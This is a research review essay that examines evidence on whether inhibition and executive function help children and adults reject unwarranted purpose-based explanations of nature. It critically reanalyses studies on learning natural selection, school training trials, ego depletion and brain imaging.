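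Even the first of these effects is doubtful so far. In the study by Zaitchik and colleagues, the body parts interview had the weakest relationship with executive function. In the study by Tardiff and colleagues, it did not correlate significantly with the computer games (0.14). Its correlation with verbal fluency was 0.38, but this may partly reflect knowledge of animals and food.

Learning vitalist biology could even make some unwarranted purpose-based explanations more tempting. A child who has learned that animals and plants need water to live has a new reason to think that rain is good for them. Liquin and Lombrozo found that adults are more likely to accept a purpose when the thing is well suited to it. If children judge purposes the same way, "rain falls so that plants can grow" may seem more convincing after a biology lesson. This is only a conjecture, but it shows why children's progress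 in biology is not a reliable measure of whether they reject unwarranted purposes.

### The missing test in children

No published study appears to have correlated children's executive function with their acceptance of purpose-based explanations for rocks, rivers or animals. The closest studies measured something else. Ronfard, Brown and colleagues (2021) examined executive function in children who were learning from a storybook how new species evolve. *Children's Cognitive Reflection Predicts Conceptual Understanding in Science and Mathematics* reports that scores on a children's version of the Cognitive Reflection Test predicted how well 152 schoolchildren understood vitalist biology and the idea that the two sides of an equation are equal.

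The children in the vitalist studies would also be too young for a good test of the suppression claim. Kelemen's first and second graders strongly preferred purpose-based explanations of nonliving things, and inhibition cannot help a child who has no better explanation to give. Executive function might therefore be unrelated to whether six-year-olds accept purpose-based explanations, even if adults do suppress them. A test with ten-year-olds would tell us more, because many of them know some physical explanations and still find purposes appealing.

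Researchers could teach such children how rocks get their shapes, check who had understood, and later ask them to choose between explanations. If executive function mainly predicted which children understood the lesson, it would be helping them construct the new theory. If it also predicted which of the children who understood later rejected purpose-based explanations, that would be evidence that it helps children express the theory, and inhibition would be one possible reason.

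Children may also learn when purpose-based explanations are appropriate without having to suppress them elsewhere. In *Young children's learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations* (2018), Lombrozo and colleagues found that four- and five-year-olds can learn both purpose-based and mechanistic explanations from examples and apply them to new cases. A child who has heard enough physical explanations of rocks might simply expect another one.

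By helping children construct a new theory of living things, executive function could also lead them to give fewer unwarranted purpose-based explanations as adults, without having to suppress any. A child with good executive function may learn more science and, as an adult, reject such explanations because he or she knows the real causes. Kelemen and Rosset's results give this idea little support, since students' Stroop scores were unrelated to their knowledge of science. But a Stroop score at twenty is a poor guide to executive function at six, and only a study that followed the same people from childhood could test the idea properly.

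## Executive function in using a theory already learned

Executive function may predict what children know about biology only because it helped them construct a new theory. To find out whether it also helps them suppress an old one, researchers need to follow children who have all learned the same scientific theory. If learning it removed the intuitive theory, as the replacement account holds, these children have nothing to suppress, and executive function should not predict who later gives an intuitive explanation. If the intuitive theory remains and children have to inhibit it, those with weaker executive function should give intuitive explanations more often.

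Ronfard, Brown and colleagues (2021) came closest to running this test in *Inhibiting intuition*. They taught children how species evolve, identified those who had understood, and interviewed them again three months later.

### The storybooks and the interviews

Natural selection conflicts with two ideas that children form early. One is that animals change because they need to. The other is that all members of a species share a fixed inner nature, which would stop one species from turning into another.

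The participants were second and third graders, mostly seven or eight years old, at two city schools in New England. Fifty-one of them heard two picture books about the piloses, an invented species that resembles anteaters. In the first book, the climate warms and the insects that piloses eat move into deep, narrow tunnels. Most piloses have wide noses, so they catch too few insects. The rare ones with thin noses eat better, live longer and have more young, so after many generations most piloses have thin noses.

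In the second book, heavy rain washes some piloses onto an island where the only food swims in deep water. Piloses with big feet, short tails and short noses catch more of it and have more young. Over many generations, their descendants become miroungas, a frog-like species that can no longer breed with piloses.

Each child gave eight interviews over four sessions:

1. Before the stories, the child explained how one invented species had changed and how another had become a new species.
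2. After the first book, the child explained the change in the piloses and then a similar change in an unfamiliar animal.
3. After the second book, the child explained how the miroungas had evolved and how another new species had.
4. Three months later, the child explained the origin of one more invented species and then of moles. Ronfard and colleagues expected moles to be the hardest case, because children already have ideas about them.

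The interview began with six factual questions, such as whether an animal with a stretchier tail would probably live for a long time in the new conditions. The interviewer then asked how the change had happened and encouraged the child to say more, without correcting anything. Children got credit for understanding natural selection if they answered at least five of the factual questions correctly, with good reasons, and explained that animals with less useful traits tended to die while others survived. A child who expressed any misconception during the interview got no credit.

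The lessons worked, at least in the short term. At the second school, 12% of the children who heard the stories could explain the origin of a new species before hearing them. Just after the second book, 64% could do so for an unfamiliar species, and three months later, 30% could do so for moles. At the first school, the share rose from 6% to 45%, but after three months the children did not do significantly better than before the stories.

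### Who learned and who slipped back

At the end of the last session, the children did the same fish flanker task that Zaitchik and colleagues used. Their score was the percentage of correct answers when the two colours of fish came in random order. They also repeated lists of digits forwards and backwards as a test of working memory.

Ronfard and colleagues first asked who had learned from the first book. They excluded children who already understood natural selection, leaving 46, of whom 28 correctly explained the change in the piloses after the story. Two children's birth dates were missing, so the analysis that adjusted for age and working memory included 44. In that analysis, each additional 10 percentage points of flanker accuracy multiplied the odds of learning by 1.76, which would raise a 50% chance of learning to 64%.

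The second analysis tests the suppression claim more directly. It included only the 28 children who had learned the theory, or 27 after adjustment for age. Each additional 10 points of flanker accuracy multiplied the odds that a child would give a misconception about moles by about 0.10. If a child had an even chance of giving a misconception, a child scoring 10 points higher would have odds of 0.1 to 1, or a probability of about 9%, and a child scoring 10 points lower would have odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. A 20-point difference on a game about fish would therefore separate children who almost always give a misconception from those who almost never do.

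Few abilities predict anything that well, and the estimate is very imprecise. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.01 to 0.91. At the weak end, the child's chance of slipping would fall only from 50% to 48%. The model fit statistics also imply that about 10 of the 28 children slipped, so different answers from one or two of them could have changed the result considerably. Odds ratios from models of this kind tend to be too extreme in small samples, particularly when several effects are estimated from so few cases.

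The published results also contain an inconsistency. They list the model's constant, the odds of a misconception for a child who scores zero on every measure, as 0.00. Since a higher flanker score lowers the odds further, practically no child would have given a misconception. Perhaps the researchers modelled the odds of avoiding misconceptions and then inverted the odds ratio but not the constant. Others can check this against the public data.

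### Other reasons for the relationship

Ronfard and colleagues conclude that executive function helped the successful learners inhibit intuitive explanations that remained after the lesson. They also argue that misconceptions could return after three months only if the intuitive explanations had existed all along. But a child who has forgotten the lesson can make up the same explanation again, for example by reasoning that moles got big front paws because they need to dig.

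The children may also have learned less than the analysis assumes. They counted as successful if they could explain the change in the piloses soon after hearing a book that explained it, but the final interview required them to apply the idea to a real animal and to the origin of a whole species. Children with good executive function may have understood the first book more deeply, and the difference may have shown only on these harder questions. Executive function would then have helped them construct the theory, and they might have had no old theory left to inhibit.

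The rule that any misconception cancels credit blurs the distinction further. A child who understood natural selection but also said that the piloses' noses simply grew would count as not having learned. The first analysis, which is meant to measure learning, may therefore partly measure how well children held back misconceptions.

The children did the flanker task only once, on the same day as the interview about moles, so a child who was tired or bored that day might have done badly on both. This cannot explain the result for learning, since the children had heard the first book months earlier, but it could inflate the much larger result for slipping back.

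The pupils at the two schools also differed. At the first school, 72% qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, compared with 15% at the second, and more of the children expressed misconceptions about moles (67% versus 48%). The models did not adjust for school or general intelligence, either of which could be related to both flanker scores and explanations.

Even if executive function did help these children express what they knew, the flanker score can't show that inhibition was the reason, because the task required them both to ignore some of the fish and to switch rules whenever the colour changed. Ronfard and colleagues therefore attribute their results to "set shifting/inhibition".

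### How many of the mistakes were about purposes

Ronfard and colleagues counted four kinds of misconception. Their published percentages imply the following numbers for the mole interview, among all 51 children who heard the stories. Some children gave more than one kind.

| Misconception | Example | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | The short legs grew as the animals got older | 10 |
| Transformation | The short legs just got longer | 18 |
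| Explicit purpose | The animals needed longer legs, so they got them | 5 |
| Other | The animals were created that way | 2 |
| At least one of these | | 28 |

Few children gave explicitly purpose-based explanations. None of the second graders at the first school did, compared with 13% of second graders and 18% of third graders at the second school. The relationship with flanker scores must therefore mostly reflect other mistakes.

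Ronfard and colleagues suggest that the first two kinds may also be tacitly about purposes, because children usually describe animals as gaining traits that help them. A child who says that the legs just got longer may be thinking that the animals needed longer legs, but may equally have no idea why it happened.

Some of the answers that counted as purpose-based are also close to correct. One example in the coding scheme is that an invented species got longer legs "because longer legs helped them get food". This answer arguably passes Wright's test, since natural selection does preserve long legs because they help animals feed. The child's mistake, if any, is about how the change happened. The interviewers' requests for more detail would often have revealed whether the child had selection in mind. Even so, the answer is very different from saying that a rock is pointy so that animals will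 not sit on it.

### Separating inhibition from set-shifting

In *The recruitment of shifting and inhibition in on-line science and mathematics tasks*, Vosniadou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues (2018) tested inhibition and set-shifting in 133 elementary school children to find out which of the two abilities matters. The children also did two tasks on science and fractions.

In one task, children saw a picture with a statement and judged whether the statement was true. Some false statements seemed right, such as "1/7 is larger than 1/5", because 7 is larger than 5. To answer correctly, children had to reject an idea that works for whole numbers.

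In the other task, children decided which of two groups something belonged to. Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, give the example of water, which a child could put with lemonade and milk or with ice and snow. The second group is the scientific choice because everything in it is H₂O, but water is also a drink, so a child can choose the scientific group without rejecting the other as false.

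Inhibition predicted accuracy only for statements that conflicted with an earlier idea. Set-shifting predicted performance on both tasks, including the parts that required no science. A review of this research, *The role of executive function in the construction and employment of scientific...* (Vosniadou, Pnevmatikos and Makris, 2018), reports the same pattern for inhibition among 203 seventh and ninth graders, using a score that combined accuracy and speed.

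The suppression claim predicts this pattern, and its recurrence in an older group makes chance a less likely explanation. But a relationship can be significant in one condition and not in another even if its true size is about the same in both. The statements that conflicted with earlier ideas were also harder. If most children judged the easier statements correctly, their scores on them would have varied too little for inhibition to predict.

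An earlier experiment, reported in *Executive Functions and Conceptual Change in Science and Mathematics Learning*, gives another reason for doubt. In it, 69 children did the same two science tasks, along with tests that combined inhibition and set-shifting. Their executive function scores were highly correlated with accuracy on the science tasks, even after adjusting for age and intelligence. But according to the 2018 review, the scores predicted accuracy on the easy items as well as the conflicting ones, which suggests a more general advantage.

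Ronfard and colleagues also point out that nobody tested what the 133 children knew beforehand. Children with good executive function might have worked out the scientific ideas during the experiment, or they might already have had them and been better at using them. The examples that Vosniadou and two colleagues describe are about fractions and categories and include no statements about purposes.

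### Counterintuitive problems at school

Brookman-Byrne, Mareschal and other researchers in London studied inhibition across a broader range of school topics in *Inhibitory control and counterintuitive science and maths reasoning in adolescence* (2018). They tested 90 pupils aged 11 to 15 at an English secondary school. The pupils judged statements that conflict with common misconceptions, such as the belief that heavy objects fall faster or that a shape with a larger area must have a longer perimeter. They also judged ordinary statements on the same topics.

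The researchers measured inhibition with a Stroop task that used numbers. A pupil who sees the digit 3 four times has to press the key for four. Pupils also did two tasks in which they had to respond quickly to most squares and hold back for a few. In the harder version, they had to hold back only when a blue square followed a yellow one, so they also needed working memory.

Pupils who slowed down less on the Stroop task judged the counterintuitive statements more accurately. Stroop scores explained 5% of the differences in accuracy after adjusting for age, vocabulary, reasoning and accuracy on the ordinary statements. Adjusting for accuracy on the ordinary statements removes at least some of the effect of knowing more science, so this is better evidence for inhibition than most of the correlations found in children.

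However, the analysis selected its predictors automatically from ten scores on the inhibition tasks, some of which measured only speed or general accuracy. This makes relationships more likely to reach significance by chance. When Brookman-Byrne and colleagues analysed science and mathematics separately, the Stroop task's coefficient was −0.18 for both subjects and was not significant for either (p = 0.080 and 0.083).

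Pupils who were better at holding back their responses in the harder task were not more accurate, but they took slightly longer over the counterintuitive statements. Perhaps they were less impulsive and gave themselves more time to think.

A larger study from the same group found less support for inhibition. In *How Do Executive Functions Influence Children's Reasoning About Counterintuitive Concepts in Mathematics and Science* (2023), Dumontheil, Wilkinson and colleagues tested 370 children from 21 English schools. Each question offered four answers, one of which was a misconception. A common misconception of this kind is that larger organisms have larger cells, when in fact they have more cells.

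The inhibition task was a version of whack-a-mole in which children pressed a key when they saw a mole but not when they saw an aubergine. To test verbal working memory, the researchers asked the children to repeat numbers in reverse order. To test visual working memory, they had the children watch a frog jump between lily pads and then reproduce its route. The table gives the correlation between each ability and accuracy on the counterintuitive questions, adjusted for age.

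| Ability | Ages 7 to 8 | Ages 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Verbal working memory | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Visual working memory | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Inhibition | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Among the younger children, only intelligence was significantly related to accuracy. Among the older children, intelligence and all three executive functions were related to accuracy, but when Dumontheil and colleagues analysed the three executive functions together, only verbal working memory made a significant contribution of its own. The coefficient was 0.27 for verbal working memory and 0.11 for inhibition. Adjusting for intelligence reduced the coefficient for inhibition to 0.03.

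Dumontheil and colleagues say that this challenges the hypothesis that children have to inhibit their intuitive beliefs. They also give two reasons for caution. First, whack-a-mole measures the ability to stop an action, which may differ from the ability to ignore a tempting idea. The children also did a flanker task, which might have been more relevant, but the researchers did not use the scores because they were too inconsistent between sessions. Second, the verbal memory task used numbers, which may have strengthened its relationship with the mathematics questions.

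The results for the older children also do not rule out a modest role for inhibition. Before adjusting for intelligence, the 95% confidence interval for its coefficient, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −0.04 to 0.26. That range includes a relationship as strong as the one Brookman-Byrne and colleagues found with the Stroop task (0.22 in absolute value).

Neither experiment was limited to people who had learned the science. The adolescents judged 55% of the counterintuitive statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the larger study, where guessing would give 25%, the younger children got about a third of the questions right and the older ones a little under half. Many wrong answers must have come from pupils who did not know the right one, and inhibition could not have helped them. The suppression claim might still hold for the pupils who did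 know. The researchers describe topics ranging from genetics to electricity, but do not mention explanations by purpose.

### Cognitive reflection and gains from a lesson

Young and Shtulman measured cognitive reflection in 142 children aged 5 to 12 with nine questions like the one about what cows drink. The children then judged statements about life and matter, such as "bacteria need nutrients", before and after a seven-minute tutorial on one of the topics.

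Children's accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose by about 9 percentage points in the topic they had studied. More reflective children improved more, even after adjustment for age. Because the gain was measured straight after a lesson, this is evidence that reflection helps with learning, but it does not show whether reflective children are less likely to revert to intuitive answers later.

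More reflective children also did better on the easy statements, such as "tigers need nutrients", where intuition is already right. Reflection scores correlated with accuracy at between 0.27 and 0.53, depending on the topic, the kind of statement and whether the children had taken the tutorial. If reflection helped mainly by correcting intuitions, it should have mattered much less for the easy statements.

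The response times also fit poorly with slow correction. Children with higher reflection scores answered faster, and their advantage was about the same for intuitive and counterintuitive statements. Age probably explains part of the difference in speed, since older children tend to read faster and score higher on reflection.

Young and Shtulman did not measure executive function. They suspect that reflection helps by making children aware of their own concepts, so that they can think about what "alive" means as well as use the word. A child might then notice that the scientific meaning differs from the everyday one. That could reduce the need for inhibition, because the child would know which meaning to use in answering the question.

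### Older adults who call moving things alive

Older adults are in some ways better than children for testing the prediction. Most of them learned long ago that plants are alive and the sun is not, and their executive function has often declined since. If they go back to childhood answers, it is probably not because they never learned the right ones.

In 2017, Tardiff, Bascandziev and three colleagues reported that healthy older adults treat nonliving things as alive more often than younger adults do. Ronfard and colleagues attribute this result to declining executive function, not to missing or fading knowledge of biology. *Is executive function foundational for conceptual learning, Harvard profs ask* (2015), a Harvard Magazine article about Carey and Zaitchik's research, describes the same mechanism more specifically, as inhibition that has become too weak to suppress "the instinct that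 moving objects are alive".

If older people still have the knowledge, their misconceptions are stronger evidence for suppression than the return of misconceptions in Ronfard and colleagues' second and third graders, who had known the theory for only three months. But it is hard to show that the knowledge is intact. A person may still be able to explain what the heart does but have forgotten a less familiar fact, such as why biologists do not count fire as alive. Age affects speed and working memory as well as inhibition, so a link with executive function in general would not show that inhibition is responsible.

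People with Alzheimer's disease make similar mistakes even when they have plenty of time to answer. According to Young and Shtulman, these patients also explicitly define life in terms of motion, which a failure to inhibit a quick answer would not easily explain. This definition suggests that they have lost the biological concept of life or can no longer retrieve it. Some healthy older people could have a milder form of the same problem.

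Whatever its cause, the older adults' mistake is about which things are alive, not what they are for. The 2007 study of Alzheimer's patients did test purpose-based explanations, but the patients' knowledge had declined along with their self-control. Researchers would learn more by asking healthy older adults why rain falls or why rocks are pointy, and checking separately that they still know the physical causes.

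## Whether inhibition is the cause

People with better executive function also tend to know more, read faster and do better on intelligence tests. Any of these advantages could lead them to reject unwarranted purpose-based explanations. Statistical adjustment can remove the influence of these advantages only to the extent that researchers measure them well. A correlation between inhibition and judgements about purposes therefore cannot show that one causes the other.

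A causal test has to change inhibition without changing anything else. Researchers would randomly choose some participants, temporarily weaken or strengthen their inhibition, check on a separate task that it had changed, and then ask all participants to judge purpose-based explanations. Participants would need to know the physical causes already, and they would also have to judge equally hard statements that don't conflict with intuition, in case the treatment made them worse at everything.

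Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tries to change people's inhibition and looks for an effect on their acceptance of purpose-based explanations. Researchers have run such experiments on children's understanding of other minds, supernatural belief and school science.

### Tiring children's self-control

According to the theory of ego depletion, people who have just used their self-control have less of it for the next task. Powell and Carey (2017) tested this in five-year-olds in *Executive function depletion in children and its impact on theory of mind*. Thirty-two children named pictures correctly and then incorrectly, for example by saying "up" when an arrow pointed down. Half then sat alone for five minutes with a closed box of toys, knowing that they could keep one if they did not look inside. The others played with the toys for five minutes.

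When the children named pictures again, the extra time they needed for incorrect names rose from 312 to 454 milliseconds in those who had waited and fell from 358 to 281 milliseconds in those who had played. Neither group slowed down on the correct names, so waiting had not made the children slower in general. Powell and Carey found the same pattern in 56 other children, who played a computer game that either did or did not require them to hold back some responses. Both results were only just statistically significant.

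The main experiment used stories about mistaken beliefs. A character hides an object in a box of packing foam and leaves, and a second character moves it. The child then points to where the first character will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to avoid pointing to where the object really is. In a control story, the second character hides a different object instead, so the child still has to remember two places but nobody is mistaken.

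Among 70 five-year-olds, those who had played with the toys answered correctly about 90% of the time for both kinds of story. Those who had waited got 91% right on the control story but only 71% when a character was mistaken. Because the children who had played found both kinds of story equally easy, this comparison avoids the problem of scale that complicates the experiments on time pressure. In another experiment, depletion also made four- and five-year-olds worse at explaining a mistaken person's actions.

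These results suggest that children can have a concept and fail to use it when their self-control is low. The suppression claim is that the same happens to adults with scientific explanations. However, the experiments do not isolate inhibition. Powell and Carey point out that children also need working memory to keep track of both the belief and the reality, and that in some theories depletion results from a loss of motivation. The children also had to set aside a fact they had just learned rather than an old intuition about nature. Davenport and Coley found that adults' skill with such stories is unrelated to their accepting unwarranted purpose-based explanations.

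The depletion method is also in doubt. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their own review of published experiments on adults found a medium-sized depletion effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Another team corrected for bias in the published results and got an estimate close to zero. Then 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people with the same procedure and found no effect.

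Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objects that the laboratories used a weakened task. People in the original study got used to crossing out every "e" in a text and then had to break the habit, while those in the replication only followed complicated rules about which letters to cross out. But *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* reports another failure to find the effect with a different, widely used task, in which people try to control their attention while watching a video. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that a later project at several sites did not settle the dispute either.

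Depletion might still be real in young children, and Powell and Carey say they reported every experiment they ran on children aged four and over. But their samples were small and the margins were narrow, so their results need independent replication before anyone relies on the method to study purpose-based explanations.

### Stimulating the brain

In *Supernatural Belief Is Not Modulated by Intuitive Thinking Style or Cognitive Inhibition* (2017), Farias, van Mulukom and colleagues tried to strengthen inhibition by applying a weak electric current to the scalp over the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region that many brain-imaging studies link to stopping an action. If people reject supernatural explanations by inhibiting them, the current should have made such explanations less appealing. Ratings averaged 3.30 during real stimulation and 3.44 during sham stimulation, a difference that was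 not significant (p = 0.24). A test of implicit associations showed no change either.

This is weaker evidence against the role of inhibition than it looks. Farias and colleagues stimulated 90 people but analysed only the 44 who became faster at the stop-signal task during real stimulation. If the current had no effect, about half of the participants would still have become faster by chance, and 44 is about half of 90. Their improvement is therefore poor evidence that anyone's inhibition had changed. The published figures are also consistent with a small effect, from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of 0.1.

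More than half of the 44 participants were Christians, spiritualists or self-described "spiritual but not religious" people, who may openly believe supernatural explanations. The suppression claim therefore makes a clear prediction only for the 18 or so atheists and agnostics.

Farias and colleagues also ran an experiment in which some of 37 participants had to keep extra information in working memory. They solved fewer puzzles on the Cognitive Reflection Test (an average of 1.06, against 1.95 for the rest), but they did not favour supernatural explanations more than the others did. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed an increase of half a standard deviation. It also taxed working memory rather than inhibition alone.

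Supernatural belief overlaps only partly with purpose-based explanation. A person who thinks an illness was sent as a punishment is explaining it by a purpose, but someone can agree that rain falls so that plants can grow without thinking anybody intended it. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* cites research that found no link in adults between belief in God and acceptance of unwarranted purposes, though Zemla and colleagues found a modest one. Even if stimulation had changed supernatural belief, researchers would still have had to test purpose-based explanations separately.

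### Training pupils to stop and think

The largest attempts to strengthen inhibition took place in English primary schools. As part of a project named UnLocke, researchers in London developed Stop and Think, a computer program that presents maths and science problems as a game show. The host reminds pupils to stop and think before they answer, and the program then blocks any answer for five seconds. Three cartoon contestants give their reasoning. One is right, one has a common misconception, and one is wrong in some other way or does not know.

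Teachers used the program with whole classes for about 12 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks. Wilkinson, Smid and colleagues (2019) describe a pilot with 456 children in *Domain-Specific Inhibitory Control Training to Improve Children's Learning of Counterintuitive Concepts*. After the pilot, independent evaluators ran two large randomised trials.

*Stop and Think* (Roy, Rutt and colleagues, 2019) reports the first trial, which involved 6,672 pupils at 89 schools. In each school, either the seven- to eight-year-olds or the nine- to ten-year-olds used the program, and the other year group was the control. About half of the control groups had their usual lessons, and the rest used a social skills program with the same cartoon characters. A later report, also called *Stop and Think* (Takala, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), describes the second trial, which involved 14,718 pupils at 173 schools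 and compared the program only with usual lessons. The table gives the effects on standard school tests, in standard deviations.

| Subject and age | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Science, both ages | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Science, ages 7 to 8 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Science, ages 9 to 10 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Maths, both ages | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Maths, ages 7 to 8 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Maths, ages 9 to 10 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

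The overall effect on science was statistically significant in both trials, and the evaluators equate it to about two months of extra progress. The overall effect on maths was not significant in either trial. Older pupils benefited more in the first trial and younger pupils in the second, so it is still unclear which age group the program suits.

Pupils who used Stop and Think did better than those who used the social-skills program, by 0.15 in science and 0.13 in maths, so the novelty of a computer game probably doesn't explain the difference. But the social-skills program contained no maths or science. Pupils who used Stop and Think also practised problems about misconceptions, heard correct and incorrect reasoning, and found out which answers were right. They could have learned more science from this without getting better at inhibition.

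Pupils in the program may also have spent more time on science. Dumontheil and colleagues, who include some of the program's developers, write that pupils got no extra time because the sessions replaced part of a maths or science lesson. But each session covered both subjects, so one held at the start of a maths lesson replaced some maths with about six minutes of science. Over 30 sessions, this could add up to three hours of science, which might partly explain why the program helped more with science than with maths.

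Direct measures of inhibition did not improve. In the first trial, pupils saw drawings of animals with the wrong heads and had to name the bodies. Those who had used Stop and Think did no better than the others (effect 0.03, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.11). Takala and colleagues object that the test's time limit may have discouraged pupils from pausing. The program's developers had predicted that general inhibition might improve, but the program may only have taught pupils to inhibit misconceptions in maths and science.

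Dumontheil and colleagues studied a smaller group more closely. Among the younger children, accuracy on counterintuitive questions rose by 12 percentage points with the Stop and Think program and by 5 in the control groups. The older children improved by about 5 points with or without it. Scores on the whack-a-mole test of inhibition improved no more with the program than without it, and children's initial scores did not predict who would benefit. Two thirds of the counterintuitive questions covered concepts from the program, so the younger children may have learned those concepts rather than a general habit of stopping to think.

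The second trial included tests designed to detect misconceptions, which could have helped to settle whether inhibition was the cause. Pupils who had used the program showed slightly fewer misconceptions in both subjects, but the differences were not significant. The tests were also very unreliable, with internal consistency between 0.13 and 0.48; researchers usually want at least 0.7.

In a better comparison, every class would get the same problems, reasoning and feedback, but only some would have to wait and be reminded to stop and think. If those classes learned more, the pause would be responsible. Even then, it might help by giving pupils time to work out the answer rather than by helping them suppress a wrong one. A test of the suppression claim would also need problems that include purpose-based explanations.

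### Brain activity in experts and students

Wilkinson and colleagues cite a study by Masson and others in which experts and novices solved counterintuitive science problems. Parts of the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers link to inhibition, were more active in the experts. Wilkinson and colleagues take this as a sign that experts inhibit intuitive answers. On this view, the novices showed less activity because they still believed the misconceptions and so had nothing to inhibit.

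Liu, Jamshaid and Wang (2024), in *Neural Mechanisms of Inhibition in Scientific Reasoning*, used light sensors on the scalp to estimate changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. Thirty science students who had passed a test on the relevant topics read 240 statements like those Shtulman and Valcarcel used, such as the claim that a pound of iron weighs more than a pound of feathers. After each statement, a signal indicated whether they should judge it or do nothing.

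The students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition conflicted. These difficulties were linked to greater activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and in the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps prepare and stop movements. Liu and colleagues conclude that both regions help people overcome misconceptions.

But activity in a region linked to inhibition does not prove that a person is inhibiting something, because the same region can have several functions. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is also active when people hold information in mind, and statements that conflict with intuition may simply take more thought. Suppose that inhibiting an idea activates a region 90% of the time, and that a hard judgement without inhibition activates it 60% of the time. A researcher who started with even odds that people were using inhibition should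 raise the probability only to 60% after seeing the activity (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)).

Liu and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing judgements with trials on which students had to hold back a response. But the signal came only after the students had read the statement, and by then many had probably begun to judge it. The two kinds of trial may therefore have involved much of the same reasoning. Liu and colleagues also cite work by Stricker and others in which students' Stroop scores did not predict how well they judged mathematical misconceptions.

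Even if a brain region's only function were inhibition, it could become active without affecting a person's answer. To show that it does affect answers, researchers would have to change its activity and see whether people's judgements changed, as Farias and colleagues tried to do for supernatural belief. None of these imaging studies examined purpose-based explanations.

### Missing knowledge

Perhaps people accept unwarranted purpose-based explanations mainly because they do not know the real causes. In Kelemen and Rosset's 2009 study, knowledge of natural selection predicted students' judgements better than their Stroop scores did. The classroom trials also fit this explanation, since science scores rose without any measurable change in inhibition.

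Even physical scientists accept more unwarranted purpose-based explanations when hurried. Supporters of the suppression claim can point out that a time limit doesn't remove knowledge, so a lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. But people also need time to recall and apply what they know, so slow recall could explain the effect of time pressure without inhibition. A physicist may have to work out why earthworms tunnel, for example, and may not have finished after 3.2 seconds.

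### A readiness to accept false statements

People may also accept unwarranted purpose-based explanations because they tend to agree with whatever they read, especially when hurried or careless. The best evidence for this comes from Roberts and colleagues, who found that time pressure made people accept more of these explanations and also more statements that were plainly false. People with low cognitive reflection scores also accepted more of both.

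A general readiness to agree cannot explain why people accept so many more unwarranted purpose-based explanations than plainly false statements even when they have no time limit. Something else must make these explanations attractive, such as how well a thing suits its supposed purpose. But readiness to agree could still account for most of the increase in acceptance under time pressure, in which case the increase would be weak evidence about inhibition.

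### Learned associations

A third possibility is that people see purposes because they learn associations between things too readily. Ongchoco, Castiello and Corlett (2023), in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, tested this in three experiments with 600 adults. To measure belief in purpose, they asked participants to imagine pairs of unrelated events and rate to what extent the first event had happened for a purpose. In one pair, a power cut forces you to do a big job by hand, and you get a pay rise.

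Participants also played the part of an allergist who works out which foods make a patient ill. Suppose food A causes a reaction, and then foods A and B together cause exactly the same reaction. B adds nothing, so people normally learn little about it, an effect called blocking. A simple rule describes why:

change in association = learning rate × (what happened − what the person expected)

If someone has learned from A to expect the full reaction, with a strength of 1, there is no surprise and B gains no association. If they expect only 0.7, the surprise is 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.2, B gains an unwarranted association of 0.06.

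In another version, people first learned that if two foods each cause a reaction, eating both causes a stronger one. They could then reason that B must be harmless, because adding it had not made the reaction worse. Ongchoco and colleagues used this version to measure reasoning from rules and the plain version to measure associative learning.

In the second and third experiments, 400 people did both versions. Those who learned too much about the redundant food in the plain version saw more purpose in life events (coefficient 0.28, p = 0.003). Performance in the version with the rule did not significantly add to the prediction (0.13, p = 0.16). According to a model of people's learning, those who saw more purpose were also more surprised by outcomes in the plain version. If this is right, people may see purpose in a coincidence because it strikes them as significant, rather than because they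 reason badly or fail to correct a first answer.

The difference between the two versions is less clear than it looks from the p-values. In the second experiment alone, the coefficients were close (0.28 and 0.21), although the difference was significant in the combined data. In the first experiment, people who did the plain version showed no reliable blocking on average. Ongchoco and colleagues also measured people's associations without changing them, so the evidence is correlational, like the evidence from the Stroop task.

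They also acknowledge that they did not test beliefs about the purpose of objects. Believing that a power cut happened for a reason is different from believing that rocks are pointy for a reason. For statements about nature in general, Shtulman and Legare found that people's intuitive theories explained much more of their difficulty than how often words occur together. Associations could still help explain why rain and plants seem to belong together. If so, people might have to inhibit the association to give a better answer, and both accounts would be partly right.

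### Predictions that could separate the explanations

An experiment could tell these explanations apart by first teaching people the physical causes of some unfamiliar natural things, along with neutral facts that contradict no intuition, such as that silver melts at a lower temperature than copper. Participants would keep studying until they were equally accurate on both. The researchers would then weaken some people's inhibition, hurry others, and repeatedly show others a thing together with its benefit, such as rain with growing plants. The table gives the simplest prediction of each explanation.

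| Explanation | Weaker inhibition | Time pressure | Repeated pairing with a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression claim | More errors about purposes than about neutral facts | More errors about purposes than about neutral facts | More errors about purposes, mainly when inhibition is weak |
| Missing knowledge | No change | Similar rise in both, if recall is equally slow | No change |
| Readiness to accept false statements | No change, or a similar rise in both | Similar rise in both | No special effect on purposes |
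| Learned associations | No change, unless people normally inhibit the association | More errors about purposes, if associations come to mind before reasons | More errors about purposes, even with normal inhibition |

The most informative result would be in the column for weaker inhibition. If people who knew the physical causes began to accept unwarranted purpose-based explanations, but judged the neutral facts as accurately as before, neither missing knowledge nor a general readiness to agree could easily explain the change. If their inhibition had clearly weakened but neither kind of judgement changed, that would be strong evidence against the suppression claim.

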